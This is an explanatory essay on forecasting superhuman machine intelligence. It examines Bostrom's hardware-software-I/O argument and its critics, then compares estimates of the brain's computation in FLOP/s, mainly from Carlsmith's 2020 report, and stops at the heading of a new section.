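# Estimating the hardware, software and input/output needed for machine intelligence beyond the human level

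## What is being estimated, and the three-part argument behind it

Since the 1970s, forecasters have tried to estimate when a machine could match the human mind, and when far more capable machines could follow, by listing what such a machine would need. The list usually has three items: hardware, meaning computing power; software, meaning the program that turns computing power into thought; and input/output (I/O), meaning the channels through which the machine receives information from the world and acts on it. Forecasters estimate how much of each would be enough and when it will exist. The human brain is the only working example of a human-level mind, so many of the numbers come from measurements of brains and guesses about what those measurements mean.

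The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the argument in six pages in *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (Bostrom 2000). He concluded that machines more intelligent than humans might well exist within fifty years, and that this possibility deserves serious attention. The journal *Futures* published the article in 2003 with five commentaries. The article is short enough that every premise is easy to see, and some of the premises are weaker than they look.

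### Human level, superintelligence, posthuman

A human-level machine intelligence can do about everything a human mind can do, at similar quality. This definition concerns performance, not consciousness. Bostrom pointed out in *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, his reply to the commentators, that his article did not claim either that the machines would be conscious or that they wouldn't. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, stipulates that intelligence means behaviour and dispositions to behave, arguing that a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it had any inner life.

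*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. The definition doesn't specify a material, so a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue could all qualify. It excludes companies and the scientific community because, although they achieve things no individual could, they do much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

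"Posthuman" is a broader and less precise term. *The Transhumanist FAQ* (Bostrom, 2003) used it for possible future beings whose capacities so far exceed ours that they would no longer clearly count as human, and said such beings could be wholly artificial. *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (Bostrom, 2008) defined a posthuman more narrowly, as a being with at least one general capacity, among healthspan, cognition and emotion, that greatly exceeds what any current human could attain without new technology. A person of ordinary intelligence who stayed healthy for five hundred years would meet this definition, so only the cognitive capacity sets a target for a computer. Posthuman-level machine intelligence therefore means machine intelligence far above the best humans, whether in speed, in the number of copies working together, or in quality of thought.

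These ways of exceeding humans have different requirements. The FAQ distinguishes weak superintelligence, a human intellect running faster, from strong superintelligence, which is smarter in kind. Bostrom illustrates the difference with a dog's brain, which would not become a human intellect however much it was sped up. Once a human-level program exists, weak superintelligence in principle needs little more than faster hardware. Strong superintelligence may need new software, and measurements of the human brain provide very little information about that software. Chalmers does not count speed as intelligence. His top category, "AI++", is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Two forecasters could therefore agree on every fact about a machine and still disagree about whether it was superintelligent.

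### FLOP, FLOP/s, ops and MIPS

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as multiplying 3.7 by 0.42. FLOP/s is how many of these a machine does each second. The two are related like distance and speed. A slow machine can do a large number of FLOP given enough time, just as a slow car can cover a thousand kilometres.

Training a system means adjusting it on data until it performs well. Forecasters measure the total computation this takes in FLOP, and the speed needed to run the finished system at the pace of human thought in FLOP/s. A computer that does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s needs 10⁸ seconds, a little over three years, to do 10²³ FLOP. A computer a thousand times faster needs a little over a day. People who write "flops" for both quantities sometimes divide a training total by the speed of a brain and mistake the result, which is a length of time, for a ratio of computing power.

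Older forecasts measure computing speed in instructions per second ("ops") or millions of instructions per second (MIPS), so 10¹² ops equals one million MIPS. According to Bostrom, the fastest supercomputer in December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10¹² ops, and a high-end PC in about 2000 ran at roughly 1,000 MIPS. He quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated that AI research had relied for decades on computers with about 1 MIPS, which Moravec compared to the brain power of an insect. An instruction may be a multiplication or may only fetch a number from memory, so any conversion from instructions to FLOP is rough. This imprecision matters less because estimates of the same quantity in this field differ by a factor of 1,000.

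None of these units measures intelligence. Ellen Jenkins, one of the commentators in *Futures*, thought Bostrom was equating levels of intelligence with speed of calculation. Bostrom replied that processing power indicates only what kind of hardware would be needed to replicate human cognition, and that intelligence, however one defines it, also depends on the software.

### The argument and its premises

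Bostrom calls input/output trivial because video cameras, speakers and robotic arms already exist. He considers the hardware close. The estimates he cites put the brain's processing power at ten to ten thousand times that of the best supercomputer of the day, and with computing power doubling about every two years, he thinks the gap will almost certainly close well before 2050.

He declines to give a date for the software, but describes two ways of getting it. Neuroscientists might learn enough about the brain's architecture and learning rules for programmers to implement the same principles, and teachers would then educate the resulting system much as they would a toddler. Or future machines might scan a particular brain in enough detail for a computer to simulate it neuron by neuron. This second approach, called whole brain emulation, would not require anyone to understand higher-level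 thought. He allows that there may be quicker ways nobody has thought of yet. He concludes that the hardware, software and I/O could all be in place within fifty years.

Set out in full, the argument needs these premises:

1. Brains produce intelligence through physical processes that a machine could reproduce.
2. Computers fast enough to run those processes, or some equivalent of them, will exist within fifty years.
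3. Somebody will know by then what program to run.
4. Good enough I/O will exist by then.
5. People able to put the pieces together will choose to do so, and nothing will stop them.

The 2003 article covers the first four and skips the fifth. Bostrom had addressed the fifth in 1998, arguing that every step towards superintelligence brings large economic payoffs, that armed forces have their own motive, and that the path has no natural stopping point. He granted that strong political forces might oppose machines at or above the human level, but thought somebody would probably build them anyway.

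Premise 1 relies on the human brain as proof that the software problem for human-level intelligence has a solution, which evolution found without foresight. Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, that people will have the capacity to emulate it, and that an emulation would be an AI. He also names opponents of each step. J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, that humans are more sophisticated than any machine. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose argued that no computational machine could emulate human cognition. John Searle and Ned Block argued that even a successful emulation might lack a mind, but this objection doesn't apply when intelligence is defined by behaviour. Chalmers answers the others by pointing out that an artificial system need not be a conventional computer. If brains exploit unusual quantum processes, engineers could build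 something that exploits them too.

That answer keeps machine intelligence possible but undermines the estimate. If brains do something that ordinary computation cannot imitate, no number of FLOP/s matches a brain, and the trend in chip speeds cannot be used to predict when machine intelligence will arrive. Bostrom finds it implausible that thought depends on quantum effects and assumes throughout that it does not. Chalmers judges that the weight of evidence favours a mechanical brain, but a hardware forecast requires the somewhat stronger claim that ordinary computers can imitate the brain's mechanism at an affordable cost.

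Premise 1 gives no date, even if one accepts it entirely. Bostrom concedes at the outset that the problem could be too hard for human brains ever to solve. Chalmers notes that evolution may have needed an enormously complex history or enormous luck, and people might be unable to reproduce either.

Premise 2 invites a different mistake. Some amount of hardware is necessary, but an estimate taken from the brain does not reveal the minimum. It gives an amount that would suffice with software as good as the brain's. Better software might manage with less; worse software might need a great deal more. When Bostrom writes that the AI efforts of the sixties and seventies could not possibly have succeeded on the hardware of their day, he treats the brain figure as a floor, and he has not shown that it is one. (In 1998 he had himself allowed that very advanced optimisation might bring the figure down.)

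Hardware is not sufficient either. In 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, extrapolated hardware trends to predict a "singularity", a runaway sequence of machines designing better machines, by 2021. It did not happen, and Yudkowsky had stopped endorsing the estimate well before then, as Chalmers records. Chalmers thinks software has always been the bigger bottleneck, which makes hardware trends a poor guide to dates.

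The hardware, software and input/output (I/O) must all be available together, so the last to arrive determines the date. Likewise, the probability of having all three by a given year cannot exceed the probability of having the least likely one. If a forecaster is certain of having the I/O by 2050, 99% sure of the hardware and 20% sure of the software, the probability of having all three by then is at most 20%. Even near-certainty about hardware therefore cannot make Bostrom's conclusion more probable than the arrival of the software.

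### Possible, feasible, likely

"Machine intelligence is feasible" can mean that no law of nature forbids it, that the parts would be available by some date if people set out to build it, or that it will probably have been built by then. A bridge across the Bering Strait, for example, is possible in principle and may be feasible by 2050 if governments pay for it, but few people would expect it to be built by then.

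These claims need different evidence. The existence of brains is evidence about possibility, while trends in chips and neuroscience are evidence about feasibility by a given date. Likelihood also depends on money, motives, politics and accidents. Bostrom wrote in 1998 that studies of physical feasibility "tell us, at best, what will happen given that people want it to happen", and that even where the demand exists, they do not show when it will happen. Chalmers qualifies his premises with the phrase "absent defeaters". A defeater is a disaster, a lack of inclination or active prevention that keeps people (or machines) from using a capacity they have.

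Readers easily lose the distinction, and authors' wording sometimes contributes to this. In the abstract of his 1998 paper, Bostrom says he will outline the case for believing that superhuman AI will exist within the first third of this century. Ten years later he added a postscript explaining that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately, that one could also outline a case against, and that all things considered he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%. Chalmers argues that there will be AI "before long", by which he means within centuries. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

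The 2003 argument changed in a similar way. The article concludes that there is no warrant for dismissing the possibility of such machines within fifty years, but in the reply Bostrom restates his claim as one of "substantial probability". A reader who puts the chance at 5% can consistently accept the first statement and reject the second, because even a 5% chance of so large an event is worth some thought. The premises support the first statement much better, since they give no date for when the software will be ready.

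### The five commentators

In his 2008 essay, Bostrom sorts objections to creating posthumans into levels. The lowest is "It can't be done". The higher levels cover cost and risk, harm to society, and doubts about whether posthuman lives would be good or would benefit us. He was writing about human enhancement, but the same levels fit the objections in the *Futures* symposium, at least as Bostrom's reply describes them. The reply is not a neutral account, since he is answering his critics.

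Ellen Jenkins and Jerry Ravetz dispute the feasibility of machine intelligence beyond the human level. Jenkins agrees that the prospect deserves attention, but she thinks Bostrom confuses progress on AI's modest goals with progress on its ambitious ones, and she finds his claim about input/output astounding. Ravetz says that anyone familiar with how IT systems malfunction will be cured of fantasies about machines that just get smarter and smarter.

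Steve Fuller accepts the fifty-year claim but disputes its importance. He argues that history depends on knowledge available to a critical mass of reasonably well-resourced people, so the spread of present-day computers matters more than a superhuman computer that ordinary people cannot access. Rakesh Kapoor challenges the desirability of AI, calling it "value-less and soul-less" and asking what it would do for the 1.2 billion people living on less than a dollar a day. Graham Molitor seems to accept all the main contentions. He mentions supercomputers faster than the one in the article, and Bostrom explains that he wrote the article in 1999.

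Fuller could be right without changing the forecast date. But if enough people shared Kapoor's objection, their society might decline to build the machines, and premise 5 would fail.

### The order of the estimate

The estimate starts with the computation that a human brain performs, which is the quantity closest to being measurable. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) assumes that sufficiently powerful computers could in principle perform any cognitive task the brain can, and asks how many FLOP/s they would need.

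The forecaster then estimates how much a machine matching that number would cost and in what year it would be available. The next step is software, starting with whether enough hardware tends to lead to the program, and Ravetz's objection applies to this question. The two main ways to get the program are to copy a brain or to train a system, and the forecaster has to estimate separately the total FLOP that training requires. The forecaster then considers I/O, along with Jenkins's objection, and after that what a machine needs to go beyond the human level. Finally, the forecaster assigns a probability to each date and decides how much those probabilities can justify.

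## How much computation a human brain performs

Brain-equivalent compute is the FLOP/s sufficient to match what a human brain does, given the right software. Forecasters estimate it by counting the signals passing between brain cells, scaling up from a part of the brain that engineers can already imitate, working back from the brain's energy use, or comparing communication within the brain to communication within a computer. Their estimates range from about 10¹² to 10²¹ operations per second, though many fall between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷.

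### Counting signals between neurons

The brain contains roughly 10¹¹ neurons, the cells that do most of its signalling. When the voltage across a neuron's membrane passes a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, down a long fibre that branches towards other neurons. A spike arriving at a synapse, the junction with another neuron, can release chemicals that raise or lower the receiving neuron's voltage, making that neuron more or less likely to fire. The size of this effect is the synapse's weight, and much of learning probably consists of changes in these weights.

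The most common estimate charges a fixed number of operations for every spike that reaches a synapse:

operations per second = number of synapses × spikes per synapse per second × operations per spike

In 1998, Bostrom estimated the brain's computation by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses per neuron, 100 signals per second at each synapse and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷ bits per second, which he gave as 10¹⁷ operations per second, counting one bit as one operation without explaining why. He thought the true value could hardly be much higher and might be much lower, because large pools of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the brain's background noise.

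Carlsmith applied the same formula in 2020 with a range for each input.

| Input | Bostrom | Carlsmith, low | Carlsmith, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes per synapse per second | 100 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Operations per spike | 5 | 1 | 100 |
| Operations per second | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

The two estimates differ because Bostrom assumes a firing rate 100 to 1,000 times higher than Carlsmith does. Bostrom's synapse count and his 5 operations per spike both lie within Carlsmith's ranges. With Carlsmith's firing rates, Bostrom's total falls to between 2.5 × 10¹⁴ and 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second.

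The evidence for the lower rate is fairly good. Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but recordings from living brains mostly show rates between 0.01 and 10, and even these may be too high, since electrodes tend to pick up the busiest cells. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex hardly fire. Estimates of energy use also support a low rate. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and that 13 would use more than the whole body. His own estimate for the cortex was 0.16. Carlsmith gives most weight to this kind of evidence. He thinks 10 spikes a second is possible, which would add a factor of ten at the top of his range, but he rejects 100.

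The computation per spike is harder to estimate. In the simplest model, a spike adds the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one addition, or 1 FLOP. The numbers needn't be precise, because a synapse's strength seems to carry only a few bits of information. The upper figure of 100 FLOP allows for complications, such as the way a spike's effect on the receiving cell rises and fades over some 20 milliseconds. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar estimates that reproducing this curve takes 40 FLOP and that learning takes at least 10 more. Several of the experts whom Carlsmith consulted found 1 to 100 FLOP per spike reasonable for learning. Others thought learning could take much more, and he counts it among his largest uncertainties.

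A brain simulation also has to compute when each neuron fires. The units in artificial neural networks use a very simple rule, which requires about 100 FLOP/s per neuron if the program applies it every 10 milliseconds. A model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, which reproduces many of the firing patterns seen in real neurons, takes 13 FLOP per millisecond. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which track the flow of ions through the cell membrane, take 120 FLOP per tenth of a millisecond, or about a million FLOP/s. For 10¹¹ neurons, the three methods require roughly 10¹³, 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s respectively.

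This is the same range as before, even though synapses outnumber neurons by at least a thousand to one, because in these budgets a neuron is updated at every time step and a synapse only when a spike arrives. A program that instead updated every synapse every millisecond would make 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second, even with a simple model of the synapse. Carlsmith regards the updates between spikes as an engineering inefficiency, since in simple models nothing changes at a synapse during that time.

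As Carlsmith reports them, the two best-known estimates by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil use the same formula. In 1999 Kurzweil multiplied 10¹⁴ connections by 200 calculations a second each to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. In 2005 he again arrived at about 10¹⁶ transmissions a second, but allowed 1,000 calculations for each one to cover complicated interactions among a neuron's inputs. The result, 10¹⁹ calculations a second, was his upper bound for a simulation detailed enough to capture someone's personality. Both estimates treat a neuron's maximum firing rate as its normal rate. At 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, 10¹⁴ connections and 1,000 calculations per spike give 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ calculations a second, which is within Carlsmith's range even with Kurzweil's very generous allowance per spike.

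Counting a system's parts can greatly overstate how much it computes. Carlsmith tries the method on a V100, a graphics chip with about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that ticks 10⁹ times a second. Somebody who didn't understand the chip might assume 1 FLOP per transistor per tick and estimate 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times the roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP/s it actually delivers. Counting a brain's parts may lead to the same mistake, since about ten variables seem to capture most of the activity in some local networks of several thousand neurons. But the count will be too low if the model of the neuron leaves out something that matters.

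### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, avoided the question of which parts matter by starting from a job that computers could already do. The retina, a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, sends its results to the brain along about a million fibres. Each fibre carries signals about one patch of the image and indicates a difference in brightness across space or over time, which amounts to detecting an edge or a movement. The retina processes about ten such images a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes

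10⁶ detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

Moravec put the brain at about 100,000 times the size of the retina, by volume. That makes 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ ops.

The last step is the most questionable. Anders Sandberg, who studies brain emulation, objected that retinal and brain tissue have different structures and work under different constraints, and preferred to scale by the number of neurons. Moravec gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000. Leaving out the retina's light-sensitive cells, which make up most of its neurons, brings the ratio closer to 10,000 and the estimate to 10¹³. Carlsmith describes the results of scaling by other measures.

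| Scaling by | Brain ÷ retina | Whole brain, from 10⁹ for the retina |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10³ to 10⁴ | 10¹² to 10¹³ |
| Energy use | 4 × 10³ | 4 × 10¹² |
| Mass or volume | 4 × 10³ to 10⁵ | 4 × 10¹² to 10¹⁴ |
| Synapses | 10⁵ to 10⁶ | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ |

Moravec defended scaling by volume because the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed, so a neuron elsewhere probably does more. But estimates of the retina's volume also differ. Moravec describes a retina less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, whereas Sarpeshkar's measurements give a volume of 0.4 cubic centimetres. By Sarpeshkar's figure, the brain is only about 4,000 times as large as the retina, and scaling by volume gives 4 × 10¹², which is less than the high figure from scaling by neuron count.

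The starting figure of 10⁹ is also incomplete, because the retina does more than detect edges and movement. It anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, adapts to light levels that vary a billionfold over a day, and suppresses the blur when the eye jumps. Researchers have since trained artificial neural networks to predict the spikes that leave the retina, and these networks need far more computation. Carlsmith estimates that, for a whole retina, a network published by Maheswaranathan and colleagues in 2019 would need about 10¹³ FLOP/s, and one published by Batty and colleagues in 2017 would need 10¹⁴. Scaling these estimates up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

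He treats these as weak evidence for a higher requirement, for good reasons. The 2019 network needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to predict a single output cell, but barely more to predict 2,500 at once, because the cells share most of the computation. The computation per cell therefore varies about two-thousandfold depending on how many cells one assumes can share a network, and nobody has built a network for a million cells. Engineers also chose the size of these networks for convenience, and nobody has shown that smaller ones would fail. On the other hand, the networks still don't reproduce everything the retina does.

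The retina may not be typical of the brain, so estimates scaled up from it could be too high or too low. Bostrom argued that evolution has probably optimised low-level tasks such as edge detection more thoroughly than higher thought. The cortex should then have more redundancy than the retina, and the true figure for the brain may be lower than the scaled-up estimate. On the other hand, the retina learns less than the cortex, its cells have fewer connections, and signals flow through it almost entirely in one direction. Several retina specialists nevertheless told Carlsmith that they were fairly sympathetic to scaling up from the retina.

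Moravec's total is equivalent to 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. He concedes that this probably isn't enough to simulate a real neuron, and says the figure applies to very efficient programs that imitate groups of a thousand neurons at a time. Bostrom noticed that writing such programs requires knowing what each group does. If the only way to find out is to build a whole working brain first, the programs will come too late for the first human-level machine. That machine might then need nearer 10¹⁷ instructions per second, with 10¹⁴ enough for its successors.

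Another estimate starts from the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes signals from the eye. An image classifier with roughly human accuracy on a standard test uses about 10⁹ FLOP per image, and people can recognise about ten images a second, so matching that rate takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith estimates that the visual cortex holds 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons. If the visual cortex only classified images, scaling up by neuron count would give 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP/s for the whole brain. But it plainly does much more. In mice, for example, activity in the primary visual cortex also depends on the animal's movements and its estimate of where it is in a maze. The classifiers also fail on altered or unusual pictures that people recognise easily. Nobody knows how much to raise the estimate to correct for these differences. Carlsmith concludes only that evidence from the visual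 cortex weakly supports the view that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s isn't much too low.

### What the brain's energy allows

The brain runs on about 20 watts, which limits how many signals it can send. In 1989 the computer scientist Ralph Merkle estimated how much energy a spike dissipates over a given distance and how many synapses it meets along the way. From these he calculated, without counting spikes or synapses directly, that the brain has enough energy for about 2 × 10¹⁵ synaptic operations a second. He also tried a direct count, multiplying 10¹⁵ synapses by 10 impulses a second to get 10¹⁶, and a calculation from the retina, which gave 10¹² to 10¹⁴. His estimates from that year differed by up to a factor of 10,000.

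Physics sets a looser but firmer limit. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvin. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, that is 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Twenty watts is 20 joules a second, so the brain can erase at most

20 ÷ (3.0 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

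Sandberg's 2016 limit was 1.6 × 10²² because he used 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, less than half what the formula gives. The difference hardly matters for an upper bound this far above the other estimates.

Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that synapses and cells use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the thermodynamic minimum energy per bit. If the whole brain were equally inefficient, it would process about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ bits a second, close to the range from counting spikes. The comparison is rough, because a bit is not a FLOP and measurements on a few kinds of cell may not hold for the whole brain.

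Landauer's principle limits how many bits the brain can erase, but this doesn't establish a limit on the FLOP/s a computer would need to replace the brain, because a physical process that uses very little energy can still take a lot of computation to simulate. Carlsmith acknowledges that the method isn't conclusive, but he finds it unlikely that the required FLOP/s exceed the limit it gives, partly because the other methods give much lower estimates.

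### Comparing internal traffic

AI Impacts, a research group, estimated the brain's computing power from how fast it moves information around. The group measured this speed in traversed edges per second (TEPS), a standard measure of how quickly a computer can follow links in a large network, and counted each spike crossing a synapse as one traversed edge. It put the brain at 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. The few computers it compared had about 1.7 × 10⁹ TEPS for every 10¹² FLOP/s. If the brain has the same ratio, its TEPS correspond to roughly 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

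The TEPS estimate is near the top of Carlsmith's range, but it relies on the same spike count as one of his methods, so it isn't independent support. AI Impacts also gives 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses and a firing rate of 0.1 to 2 spikes a second, and multiplying these reproduces its TEPS range exactly. The main difference is that the TEPS method uses about 590 FLOP per spike instead of 1 to 100. The 590 comes from how engineers balanced calculation and communication in a few machines. Moving data is a common bottleneck in large computers, and a brain might have a very different balance because it keeps memory and processing in the same tissue. Carlsmith mentions the method mainly to encourage further work and says he hasn't vetted the numbers.

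Some experts also argue that, because a neuron receives and sends only a limited number of bits, the computation in between can't be very complicated. This doesn't strictly follow, because a problem with a short input and output can still take a lot of computation. Factoring one 800-bit number, for example, took about 900 years of processor time. Neurons probably don't factor large numbers, and Carlsmith suspects that a good version of the argument exists, but nobody has yet used it to produce a numerical estimate.

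### The overall range

Carlsmith relies most on estimates based on the brain's mechanisms, which range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is required. The second figure is a million times the first, and his estimates are consistent with an almost 50% chance that more than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is required.

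His confidence rests partly on judgement. He is a philosopher by training, and although he consulted more than thirty experts, he points out that they may lean towards lower requirements. Neuroscientists have not agreed on how detailed a model of a neuron needs to be. He finds the reasons for going below 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ more convincing than the reasons for going above it, but adds that it is generally easier to show that an amount is enough than that it is necessary. The main objections all concern the upper end.

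### Complicated neurons

Dendrites are the branches on which a neuron receives most of its inputs. In the simplest models, they just pass signals on to the cell body. Real dendrites can combine signals in more complicated ways and produce their own spikes. One set of recordings from living animals found these spikes to be five to ten times as frequent as ordinary spikes. If every neuron is a small computer, an estimate of a few FLOP per spike is far too low.

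Beniaguev, Segev and London (released in 2019, published in 2021) tried to measure how complicated one neuron is by training artificial neural networks to imitate it. They fed random inputs to a detailed simulation of a large cortical neuron and trained the networks to predict its voltage and spikes millisecond by millisecond. They needed a network with seven layers of 128 channels each. When they removed the effects of NMDA receptors from the simulated neuron, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. Carlsmith calculates that the seven-layer network requires about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. If each of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons needed such a network, the total would be 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, twenty thousand times the top of his range.

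This is the best evidence for a very high figure, but it is weaker than it looks. The three researchers expected that a smaller network could make the same predictions. They also required more precision than a brain may need. When Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman altered one spike in a large simulated network, its whole pattern of firing changed within half a second, yet real brains keep working despite constant noise of this kind. Finally, the three researchers' network predicted the behavior of another computer model, which may overstate or understate the complexity of real neurons.

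Predicting a system can take more computation than the system itself can perform. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to predict but can't do a supercomputer's work. The three researchers proposed testing a neuron's abilities directly, by teaching a single living neuron to do something that a seven-layer network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be very strong evidence that simple models leave out most of what a neuron can do. Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who advised Carlsmith, is very sceptical that a neuron could learn such a task.

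Dario Amodei, another adviser, argued that the tree structure of dendrites limits how much computation they add. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs, at 1 FLOP each, and then applies one non-linear step of 10 FLOP, for a total of 1,010. If it instead has ten dendritic branches, each of which adds up 100 inputs and applies its own non-linear step before passing the result to the cell body, the neuron can do more interesting things, but the total rises only to 1,120. A branching tree can't have more branch points than inputs, so even the most elaborate version needs about eleven times as many FLOP as the simplest.

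The argument works if the program processes every input at every time step, but much less well if it saves computation by processing inputs only when a spike arrives. A neuron with 1,000 inputs, each active once a second, receives on average one spike per millisecond, which takes 1 FLOP to process. If the neuron also has 100 branches and the program has to recalculate all of them every millisecond, the computation required rises at least a hundredfold. Carlsmith thinks a program could probably avoid recalculating so often, and most models of dendrites use fewer branches. He still considers dendrites the largest uncertainty in working out when neurons fire.

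In 2015 the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers estimated the brain's computation at 10²¹ FLOP/s, including computations that dendrites and other parts of the neuron might perform. This works out to 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron, about 10,000 times what is needed to simulate a neuron with the Hodgkin–Huxley equations. At Carlsmith's firing rates, it is between a million and a hundred million FLOP for every spike that reaches a synapse.

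It is also only about seven times smaller than the number of bits the brain could erase if it were perfectly efficient. A FLOP on an ordinary chip erases many bits, so a brain that literally performed 10²¹ of them would have to work at or beyond the physical limit, and Laughlin's measurements put real tissue a very long way from it. A defender of the figure can answer that the brain doesn't perform FLOP at all, and that imitating its chemistry on a digital computer might simply be expensive. That is possible. But then the figure is the price of one detailed way of imitating a brain, and it gives no reason to think a machine needs that much detail to think as well as a person. (With enough detail the price has no obvious ceiling. Simulating individual molecules would take 10⁴³ FLOP/s.)

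### Glia and slow chemistry

About half the brain's cells are not neurons. Most of these are glia, some of which help control behaviour, although biologists long thought glia only supported neurons. In zebrafish, glial cells called astrocytes accumulate evidence that the animal's current actions are failing and then trigger a change of behaviour. Neurons also communicate by releasing chemicals that spread through the surrounding tissue and can change how whole circuits respond.

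These mechanisms don't necessarily add much to an estimate that already covers spikes and learning. Better counts put the ratio of glia to neurons at about one to one, rather than the ten to one that textbooks used to give. If a glial cell took as much computation to model as a neuron, including all of them would roughly double the estimate, which is a small change compared with a range that spans a factor of 10,000. By one estimate, a non-neuronal cell uses about 3% as much energy as a neuron, so it seems unlikely that such cells do most of the brain's computing.

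The spreading chemicals are slow and imprecise. Neuropeptides are a common type, and releasing one packet can take about 400 spikes. The chemical then drifts towards a whole population of cells over seconds or minutes. Bostrom argued similarly in 1998 that the balance of these chemicals is crucial to a working brain but contains very little information compared with the pattern of synapses.

Slow processes can still be numerous and complicated, which weakens this reply. A single human astrocyte may touch around two million synapses. Eve Marder, a neuroscientist who studies small circuits in crustaceans, told Carlsmith that fast and slow processes in the nervous system interact, and that researchers treat them separately partly because of the limits of experiments and computers. If a simulation had to update all the slow variables as often as the fast ones, it could need much more computation.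 Carlsmith guesses that it doesn't have to, mainly because most computational neuroscientists treat these mechanisms as secondary. He admits that they may do so because of outdated assumptions or poor instruments.

### Quantum effects

The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff propose that the brain uses coherent quantum states in microtubules, the protein tubes that help give cells their shape. If they are right and human thought depends on these states, an estimate based on counting spikes leaves out computation that is essential to thought.

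The usual objection to the idea that the brain relies on quantum computation is that the brain is too warm and wet. The physicist Max Tegmark argued in 1999 that the quantum states involved would break down far too quickly to affect the firing of neurons. Carlsmith and Bostrom both leave quantum effects out, as most scientists would, but neither tries to prove that they can safely be ignored.

Jack Tuszynski estimated in 2006 that microtubules would contribute about 10²¹ FLOP/s if they processed information through ordinary physics. Like Dettmers's total, this estimate counts what the components might be able to do. Carlsmith leaves microtubules out, partly for lack of time and partly because his impression is that neuroscientists rarely discuss them as a way of processing information.

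### Whether "operations" is the right unit

Some critics say it makes no sense to measure a brain in operations per second. They are right that a brain is very unlike a digital computer. It has no central clock, its signals are partly analogue and noisy, and it stores memories in the same place it uses them. The choice of unit has also affected the estimates. In 1958 the mathematician John von Neumann counted the impulses neurons receive, ignored synapses, and got about 10¹¹ bits a second. Bostrom converted bits to operations one for one, and Moravec counted instructions on a 1990s computer.

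The complaint defeats the claim that a brain "performs" 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but not the claim that a computer with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s could do the same tasks. Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a summary of Carlsmith's findings, explains the difference with an analogy. Suppose you want to build a brick bridge over a river, and the only existing bridge is made of steel. You may be able to work out that 100,000 bricks would be enough to do the same job, but there is no clear answer to how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to.

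A computer needs memory as well as speed. Bostrom argued in 1998 that forecasters could concentrate on speed, because a synapse that handles 100 signals a second and stores about one byte demands much more of the processor than of the memory. His argument depends on that firing rate. At the corrected rate of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, and 1 FLOP per spike, 10¹⁴ synapses need only 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, but they still need 10¹⁴ bytes, or 100 terabytes, to store their weights.

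The computer must also move those weights to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Carlsmith assumes adequate memory and communication, but says that in practice FLOP/s are often not the bottleneck in modelling brains. When Izhikevich ran a simulation on the scale of a human brain, storing all the synaptic weights would have taken 10,000 terabytes. He didn't have that much memory, so his program regenerated the brain's wiring at every step.

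## From a number of operations to a machine and a date

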